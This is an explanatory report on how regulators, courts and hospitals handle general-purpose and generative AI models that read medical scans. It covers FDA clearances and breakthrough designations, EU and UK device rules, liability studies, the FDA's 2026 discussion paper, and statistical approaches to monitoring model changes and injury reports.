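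Suppose a company then wants to connect the same chatbot to hospitals' imaging systems and sell it as a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports. The product has a medical purpose and analyses images, so it is a device and the company needs FDA authorisation before selling it. That company, rather than the chatbot's maker, would normally be responsible for the evidence supporting authorisation. It would also need the maker to keep the tested version available or give ample notice of any change.

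The company could avoid most of this by leaving the images out. If the radiologist dictated the findings and the model drafted only the impression, the FDA would probably not enforce device rules. It is harder to classify products like the one described in Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026), which collects findings from AI models the practice has chosen and puts them into the radiologist's usual template. The FDA treats the output of legally marketed detection software as medical information, not as an image, so the status of such a tool may depend on which models supply the findings.

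The law is least clear for a hospital that builds its own tool. FDA regulations exempt licensed practitioners from registration and 510(k) requirements when they make or alter a device solely for use in their own practice. That exemption fits a radiologist who writes a program for a small group practice, but it less clearly fits a hospital chain running a model like Michigan's Neuro-VL at dozens of sites. If the hospital sells the tool to others, it is subject to the same rules as any other manufacturer. Either way, the hospital takes on the work of testing and maintaining the model, whether or not the FDA reviews the results.

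### What has the FDA cleared?

Radiology accounts for 1,094 of the 1,430 devices in AuntMinnie's count, or 76.5%. The share was lower in the second quarter of 2026, when 59 of the 86 newly authorised devices were in radiology. Almost none of these products resemble a chatbot. The ones closest to the models in question here have the following status:

| Product | Status in the US | Use |
|---|---|---|
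| Aidoc CARE Multi-triage CT Body | Cleared, January 2026 | Flags 11 urgent conditions on body CT |
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Cleared, announced September 2026 | Marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays |
| UpDoc | Cleared, December 2025 | Gives insulin instructions from a clinician's plan |
| Cognita Chest X-Ray | Breakthrough designation, March 2026 | Drafts chest X-ray reports |
| Aidoc First Read | Breakthrough designation, June 2026 | Drafts chest X-ray reports |
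| Harrison.ai draft reporting | Breakthrough designation, November 2026 | Drafts radiology reports |

The FDA (2026) cleared Aidoc's CT product on 7 January. The product looks for conditions including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and injuries to the liver or spleen. Aidoc fine-tuned it from a foundation model, then locked the algorithm so that it does not change with use. The already-cleared device used as the comparison was Aidoc's software for tears in the aorta. The new product may only alert clinicians to a suspected finding and may not move other scans down the queue. Its preview images carry a warning that they are not for diagnosis.

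Aidoc tested the software on stored scans from six US sites, with 280 cases for each condition, and compared its results with the diagnoses of three senior radiologists. Sensitivity ranged from 94.0% to 99.3% and specificity from 95.7% to 99.3%. These figures are far better than any general-purpose model has achieved on comparable tasks. However, about half of the cases for each condition were positive, and a larger share of alerts are false when a condition is rarer. If only 2% of scans showed appendicitis, slightly fewer than half of the appendicitis alerts would be correct.

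The false alarms also add up across conditions. If they were independent, about 24% of scans with none of the 11 conditions would raise at least one alert (the 11 specificities multiply to 76%). The real share is probably lower, because one confusing scan may set off several alerts. A hospital would need to measure it, since the FDA's summary gives specificity only for each condition separately.

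DeepHealth's product also uses a foundation model. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), it detects and locates suspected abnormalities. Like Aidoc's, it is a medical product with a fixed set of outputs.

UpDoc does use a large language model, but for conversation. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that patients talk to the app while a fixed algorithm calculates their insulin doses under a plan set by their own doctor. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app never mentions a language model and lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". UpDoc supplied software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. That evidence may be reasonable when the language model can't change a dose, but it would not justify clearing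 a model that makes the diagnosis itself.

An FDA breakthrough designation gives a company earlier and closer contact with the agency while it develops a promising device, but it is not a clearance, so the company still can't sell the device for that use. Cognita's product is reportedly the first generative AI model in radiology to receive the designation (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). Cognita claims an 18% gain in reading efficiency, based on preliminary internal data. Aidoc's First Read received the designation in June, with preliminary reports planned for more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*).

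Harrison.ai announced the latest designation on 27 November. Its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), reports a pilot study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49%. The company also says its drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, which is encouraging, but it gives no figure for the errors the drafts introduced. According to the release, 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. The rest have not all failed, since many are still in development, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a designated product will soon be on sale.

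As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have cleared any general-purpose model to read medical images, or any generative product that drafts radiology reports from them. The best evidence is that the companies closest to clearance were still announcing designations. This is hard to confirm because a clearance can go unannounced for months, as UpDoc's did for about six, and companies often describe their models vaguely. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) identified 14 cleared devices that use or probably use foundation models or similar designs, but only two of the FDA's summaries, both for Aidoc products, contained the term "foundation model".

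### Should experienced companies be able to skip the review?

In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let a company that already had a 510(k) clearance for radiology AI release further products of similar types without a new clearance (Carey, *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*). In return, the company would monitor those products after release, publish information about them and train users. The petition covered software for triage, detection and diagnosis, but not report drafting.

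Harrison.ai's main argument was that slow reviews also harm patients. Manufacturers offer many more AI findings in Europe and Asia than in the US, where they often seek clearance for only a few narrow tasks. The company later wrote in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that it had never aimed to reduce safeguards, and that most commenters agreed the gap was real.

Most of the comments nevertheless opposed the petition. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes Dana Smetherman, head of the American College of Radiology, who warned that an exemption could allow "strategically flexible interpretations". She said members worried that companies with little regulatory experience might wrongly decide they were exempt.

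The FDA refused the petition for a radiology AI 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026. Carey reports its reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency argued that one clearance doesn't show that a company can develop a different product well, because each task needs its own data, expertise and reference standard. It also objected that companies would have judged the risks and designed their own monitoring, with no way for the FDA to assess their plans. The FDA suggested change control plans instead.

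Its strongest evidence came from past applications. The FDA had first put on hold every application for one type of detection software that it cleared over several years, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had a clearance, so the holds cast doubt on the idea that experienced companies reliably get the testing right on their own. A hold doesn't prove that the product was unsafe, since the company may only have had to repeat an analysis.

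The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a product's performance changed. The FDA replied that a radiologist often can't tell a true alarm from a false one on a mammogram without a biopsy. The experiments on automation bias support the FDA here, because even very experienced radiologists accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions. Harrison.ai has a fair point about delay, but neither side measured how many patients the missing products would have helped or harmed. The gap in available findings therefore doesn't show how much patients lost.

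### What are the rules in Europe and the UK?

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also depends on the maker's intended purpose. Its Rule 11 classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if the decision could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product or the maker's systems before the product goes on sale. A tool that drafts chest X-ray reports could easily fall above class IIa, because missing a collapsed lung can be fatal.

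The rules for tools that hospitals make themselves are clearer in Europe than in the United States. A European hospital may make a device and use it in-house without assessment by a notified body if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital has to document the design and review its experience with the device, and it can't transfer the device to another organisation.

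The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. An AI system is "high-risk" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. Its maker will have to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Medical Device Regulation still applies to radiology software during the delay. The Act also places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models, but meeting them doesn't show that a model can read a scan.

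In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) takes much the same view of intended purpose. It said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that one a company adapts or directs towards a medical purpose probably is. Britain's regulations date from 2002 and follow older European rules, which put much software in the lowest class, where companies can certify most products themselves. The government has planned to move more software into higher classes. Until it does, a British product may carry the mark without anyone outside the company having examined the evidence, so buyers should check its class too.

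### What does clearance not prove?

FDA clearance applies to a particular version of a product for a stated use. Aidoc's CT software has clearance to flag suspected appendicitis. A radiologist who took the absence of a flag as proof of a healthy appendix would be using the software for something the FDA did not review. The clearance also doesn't cover other products that Aidoc builds on the same foundation model, such as First Read, which needs its own.

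Clearance also doesn't prove that patients benefit. Aidoc's test used stored scans, so it couldn't show whether anyone was treated sooner. A hospital still needs the local acceptance test described earlier, even if the product has 510(k) clearance.

The FDA's letter to Aidoc states that finding a new device substantially equivalent to an existing one does not mean the agency has determined that the new device complies with the rest of the law. Federal rules treat it as misleading for a company to suggest that a 510(k) clearance amounts to official approval. But many headlines, including AuntMinnie's, call these clearances approvals.

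A cleared product still deserves much more trust than an uncleared chatbot, because its maker had to define the task, test a fixed version and show the results to a sceptical reviewer, and must report serious harm after release. Nobody has done this for a general-purpose model that reads scans.

### Who is liable when the AI is wrong?

In the US, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the harm. Following a machine's advice is not in itself a defence. The radiologist signs the report and the surgeon operates, so courts are likely to examine their conduct first. A hospital may also be liable for its employees' mistakes, or for carelessly choosing or maintaining a system.

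Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so researchers have surveyed mock jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults stories about a doctor who received AI advice on treatment. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor.

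In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. The shares were about 73% and 50% for the bleed, and about 79% and 64% for the cancer.

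This could push radiologists to accept alarms they doubt, as two radiologists in the aneurysm study already felt compelled to do. One remedy is to tell jurors how often the system is wrong. When Bernstein and colleagues did so, participants were more lenient towards the radiologist, especially in the bleed case. A radiologist who had overruled a cleared product could point to its measured error rates, but a chatbot would usually have no such figures for the task.

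Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may also protect the radiologist in court, as well as preserving an independent opinion. In a later experiment by the same group, about three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, compared with a little over half when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. Participants in all of these experiments judged short written stories, without hearing experts or deliberating as a jury, so the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size.

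Patients can also sue the maker. In the US, premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's manufacturer under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, but 510(k) clearance generally does not, so almost all makers of radiology AI remain open to such claims. In the EU, a new product liability directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient harmed by a chatbot's reading of a scan would have a harder case against the chatbot's maker if the maker had told users not to rely on it for diagnosis. The claim would then fall mainly on the clinician who relied on it anyway and the hospital that allowed its use.

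## How can a model that accepts any question, and may change, be tested and monitored?

A company that makes software to detect brain bleeds can test it on a few thousand head scans, because every input is a head scan and every output is "bleed" or "no bleed". A general-purpose model accepts any image and any question. Suppose a tool built on one has to recognise 100 findings in scans from five manufacturers' machines, and doctors word their requests in ten common ways. That makes 5,000 combinations, and testing 100 cases of each would take half a million scans. The FDA acknowledges that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

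The model may also change after the test. A company that sells such a tool often accesses the model over the internet, on computers controlled by a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. If the developer alters the model, the tool can give different answers even though the company has changed nothing. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering several ways to control changes, from a note in the company's own quality records to FDA authorisation beforehand. The company can't apply any of these controls to a change it doesn't know about.

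The FDA discusses both problems in a paper it released on 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. The law firm Covington suggests in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

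The paper covers only medical devices, so it would not affect a radiologist who pastes a scan into ChatGPT. The FDA has little experience with generative products. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. UpDoc's diabetes app, described earlier, seems to be an exception.

### How would the FDA judge the risk?

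The FDA would place each function of a product on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions:

- Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack.
- Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
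- Action under a clinician's supervision.
- Fully autonomous action.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong answer could do, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, although both only provide information. Software that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed strep infection would be less risky than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

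The same output may also be riskier if it goes to a patient instead of a professional, or to a generalist instead of a specialist, because patients and generalists are less able to spot a mistake. A firm instruction is just as directive when "talk to your doctor" is added to it.

These examples suggest the following positions for three uses in radiology and surgery:

| Use | How independently it acts | Harm from a wrong answer |
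|---|---|---|
| Checking a report's text for contradictions | Non-directive information | Usually limited |
| Drafting chest X-ray reports | Between action-directing information and supervised action | Up to severe, if the draft omits a collapsed lung |
| Warning a surgeon before a cut | Action-directing information | Severe |

The drafting tool's position is debatable. Crowell & Moring cites assigning a diagnosis as an example of taking action, but a maker could argue that a draft is only information until a radiologist signs it. The risk would be higher if an emergency doctor acted on the draft at night, before a radiologist had read the X-ray.

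One weakness of the grid is that its first axis makes the live warning look safer than a supervised action, because the warning counts as information. Yet the surgeon may have only seconds to question the warning, while a supervised action that a clinician can review the next day may leave much more time to catch a mistake.

A general-purpose model's place on the grid can also change during one conversation. A radiologist might ask a text-checking tool whether two sentences conflict, then ask whether the patient needs a biopsy. The FDA would therefore assess realistic conversations as a whole. Innolitics recommends that makers reduce the problem by restricting what users may ask, but every restriction removes some of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model attractive.

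Covington notes that the FDA doesn't specify which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. Text checking might not need FDA review.

### What would the maker have to test?

The FDA would assess the finished product, including its prompts and safeguards, so a high score for GPT-6 on a medical exam would not be enough for a drafting tool built on GPT-6. The assessment would begin with benchmarking, meaning large-scale tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which the FDA would choose those that suit the product. The last column shows how each one applies to a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports.

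| Group | Element | Example for X-ray drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising and escalating danger | Marks a collapsed lung as urgent, but not every X-ray |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Declines to read a knee X-ray |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | Expresses doubt when the image is blurred |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and fidelity to the task | Follows current advice on lung nodules |
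| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Considers alternatives before settling on pneumonia |
| Clinical proficiency | Measurement and calculation | Gives the right size for a nodule |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Words the draft clearly, without false assurance |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | Gives the same findings when the request is reworded |
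| Generalizability | Performance in subgroups | Works as well for women as for men |
| Agentic | Safe planning and use of tools | Asks a clinician before ordering a further scan |

Makers would set the pass marks in advance, and assessors would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The FDA would apply the same rule to assessors that are themselves language models.

These elements cover many of the failures researchers have found in general-purpose models, including misplaced confidence and sensitivity to wording. But none of the ten specifically covers whether the answer depends on the image, so a model that writes a plausible draft from the request form alone could do well on several of them. For radiology, the FDA would need to add a test such as swapping one patient's X-ray for another's.

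The second part of the assessment is clinical confirmation, which could take five forms. In order of increasing rigour, they are:

- a retrospective test on real patients' data
- shadow deployment
- sessions with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' assessment of the product's answers in real cases
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

Actors would help test a chatbot that interviews patients but not a program that reads X-rays. The list doesn't include the reader study, although the law firm WSGR notes that for some uses the FDA might assess the clinician and the software together. For open-ended answers, the FDA might compare the product with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes compare the product with the care a patient would otherwise get, such as a delayed reading or none.

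The FDA suggests voluntary "master files" to help makers who know little about the model they are renting. OpenAI, for example, could give the FDA confidential details of a model's design, training data, known failures in health care and schedule for announcing updates. With OpenAI's permission, a maker could refer to the file without seeing it. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out, and the maker would still have to show that its own product works. The FDA concedes that developers have little reason to take part and asks what would persuade them.

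### Is testing a model like licensing a doctor?

The FDA calls its approach "competency-based" and compares it with the way doctors qualify, through exams, supervised practice and later reassessment. Patients already trust doctors, although no exam could cover every case a doctor will meet. Whether they should trust a model on the same basis depends on several assumptions.

An exam works only if someone who answers its questions correctly can also answer most of the questions it leaves out. That is roughly true of doctors because human abilities tend to be correlated, and a person who can interpret a brain scan can almost certainly count the mugs on a table. Models' abilities are much less even, and even the best models sometimes fail image questions that most people find easy. A model's exam score is therefore weaker evidence than a doctor's of how it will handle questions that weren't on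 the exam.

Licensing also depends on the person who passed the exam being the one who practises. Doctors' abilities usually change over years, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight and keep the product name. But the developer can also repeat the whole exam every night, which is more often than any doctor would accept. Models may therefore have the advantage here, provided that somebody retests them.

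The supervised practice used to train doctors doesn't transfer well to models. A trainee works for years under senior doctors, who learn what the trainee can handle alone. Trainees can ask for help when they are unsure and learn from corrections, but many models are almost as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, and a model in use doesn't normally learn from a radiologist's edits. Radiologists are also less reliable as supervisors of models, since they often accept wrong suggestions.

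A careless doctor can be sued or lose their licence. Such penalties can't deter a model, so a company has to face penalties instead. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how an "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability.

In the United States, a medical licence is general, and the law would let a dermatologist remove a gallbladder. Hospitals prevent this by granting each doctor "privileges" for particular procedures, based on training and results. The FDA's approach is more like granting privileges than licensing, because the FDA would assess each product for its intended use. A general-purpose model would then need separate evidence for chest X-rays and for surgical video.

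### Should the FDA accept more uncertainty before sale?

The paper's most contested idea is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if monitoring after sale is stronger. A drafting tool might then go on sale after a retrospective test and a shadow run, with close monitoring instead of a large trial.

Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, whereas monitoring follows the version in use and can catch failures nobody predicted. It also says the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics is paid to help such companies through FDA review, but its point about changing versions is sound.

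In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) is more doubtful that it will happen. The FDA has offered this trade for other devices before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. The FDA may also need new legal powers to enforce the monitoring. She also raises the more basic problem that the paper doesn't explain how a maker should define what a product with such varied outputs is supposed to do. Without that definition, nobody can set a pass mark for the product, either before or after sale.

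The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. MedTech Dive reports that companies in a pilot called TEMPO can collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant offers telephone therapy with an AI voice agent.

The main objection to the trade is that monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients. The strength of this objection depends on how many patients the errors would reach and who would do the monitoring.

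### What did doctors, companies and patients ask for?

The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies, and their advice varied widely (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for clear criteria and worked examples. The Chamber, a business lobby whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, worries that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead makers to design around them instead of reducing risk. It also rejects general "competency" and wants the FDA to test specific tasks. Testing specific tasks would suit its members, but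 the evidence also supports it, because a model's results on one task poorly predict its results on another.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the makers of these devices to be responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate their products. Providers would also save money and face fewer lawsuits.

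The American College of Radiology (ACR) announced it was preparing a response. In late 2025, it stressed local acceptance testing and governance in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices. The ACR represents more than 40,000 radiologists and related specialists, and it runs monitoring and accreditation programmes that would gain users if the FDA agreed.

In that same earlier consultation, AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring, MedTech Dive reported. According to 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment managers, the American Hospital Association wanted monitoring to focus on higher-risk devices and raised the problem of cost, which rural hospitals would find hardest to pay.

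Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic illnesses, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Such oversight would cover patients who upload scans at home, whom the FDA's paper leaves out.

Most of these parties would like somebody else to do much of the monitoring, but none could do it alone, because the developer knows when the model changes, the maker knows how its product uses the model, and the hospital finds out what was really wrong with the patient.

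### How would a hospital notice a change?

The simplest protection is to stop the model from changing. A company that builds a product on a model can "pin" the product to one dated version and require the model's developer to give notice before withdrawing that version. Changes to the prompt, the software that converts the images or the hospital's scanners can still alter the answers, and developers eventually retire old versions. People who use an ordinary chatbot website usually can't pin a version.

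A maker can check for unannounced changes by running the product on the same stored cases every night. Suppose it uses 500 chest X-rays, and on a normal night 10 answers differ from the reference run because the model's output varies. If the alarm is set at 20 differences, random variation alone will set it off about once a year. An update that changes 30 answers will almost certainly trigger it on the first night. An expert then has to review the changed answers, since the new ones may be better. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, has proposed reusing a maker's original premarket test data in a similar way for some devices.

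The stored cases gradually stop resembling the hospital's patients. If the developer uses them for training, the model will also do better on them than on new X-rays. Independent clinicians therefore need to review samples of real cases too. The samples should include reports that radiologists signed without editing, because some will contain errors the radiologists missed. Reviewers should read the image before the model's draft, or they may miss the same errors.

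Software can also monitor for drift by tracking figures that don't require knowing the right answer, such as the share of X-rays with a reported abnormality or the share of drafts that radiologists edit. A drift alarm doesn't identify the cause, so someone has to investigate. If the share of abnormal X-rays rises from 30% to 40%, the cause could be a flu outbreak, a new scanner or a changed model. If radiologists edit fewer drafts, the model may have improved, or they may have stopped checking.

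The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, and how to evaluate them. These systems could read far more reports than people can. But in Wind and colleagues' tests, different language models often chose the same wrong answer, so a supervising model might approve errors it was meant to catch.

A registry pools results from many hospitals. The American College of Radiology has one for AI, called Assess-AI, which it presented to the FDA's advisers in November 2024. Assess-AI compares the output of AI products with radiologists' reports. This works well for a program that runs separately from the radiologist, but less well for one that drafts the report. If the radiologist overlooks an error in the draft, the error stays in the signed report, and the two agree. For drafting tools, a registry would need to compare the drafts with later diagnoses or independent rereadings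 of the images.

### How long would it take to detect a doubling of a rare error?

Suppose that one in 1,000 signed chest X-ray reports contains a serious error from the model's draft, and an update doubles that rate. For a 90% chance of detecting the doubling and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital would have to check about 13,000 reports and raise the alarm if it found 20 or more errors. It would expect 13 errors at the old rate, with about a 4% chance of finding 20 or more, and 26 errors at the doubled rate, with about a 90% chance of finding 20 or more.

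At one error in 1,000, expecting 13 takes 13,000 checked X-rays. If the hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day, the time depends on how many of them experts reread:

| Share of X-rays reread | Time needed | Extra serious errors in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 130 days | 13 |
| 20% | 1.8 years | 65 |
| 5% | 7.1 years | 260 |

Rereading everything would eliminate any saving from the drafts. Rereading 5% is more realistic, but the developer would probably have replaced the model several times in seven years. The calculation also assumes that the experts find every error.

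Surgery is even harder to monitor. At the current bile duct injury rate of 0.28%, a hospital that removes 500 gallbladders a year would need about nine years to detect a doubling. A registry of 100 such hospitals would have enough operations in about five weeks, if every hospital reported every injury and recorded which version of the model the surgeon had used. Detection would take somewhat longer because some injuries are discovered only weeks after the operation.

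It is therefore reasonable to accept less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward when errors are frequent, easy to notice and easy to reverse, like false alarms from a text checker. This is a bad trade for live surgical guidance, because each error found through monitoring may have left a patient with a cut bile duct.

### What do injury reports show?

US device makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. A February 2026 Reuters investigation, based partly on these reports, found at least 1,401 from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of those reports mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

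Reuters looked most closely at the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, added AI in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. From late 2021 to November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with injuries to at least 10 people. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

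Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused any of the injuries.

Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but this doesn't prove that the AI caused more injuries. MAUDE doesn't record how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi. If they used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation hardly changed. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt more reports, several reports can describe one event, and a report may not make clear whether the surgeon was using the AI feature. Sinus surgery takes place close to the brain and major arteries, so these injuries also happen without AI.

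None of this rules out TruDi as a cause either, because many injuries are never reported to the database. To find out whether the AI caused injuries, investigators would need the number of operations done with and without it, and the system's logs from the operations that went wrong.

The database is even less informative about general-purpose models than about TruDi, a task-specific product. A company that doesn't sell its chatbot as a medical device has no duty to file device reports about it. A tumour that a chatbot missed may be found a year later, when nobody remembers asking it about the scan. So the lack of injury reports about chatbots isn't evidence that they are safe to use on scans.
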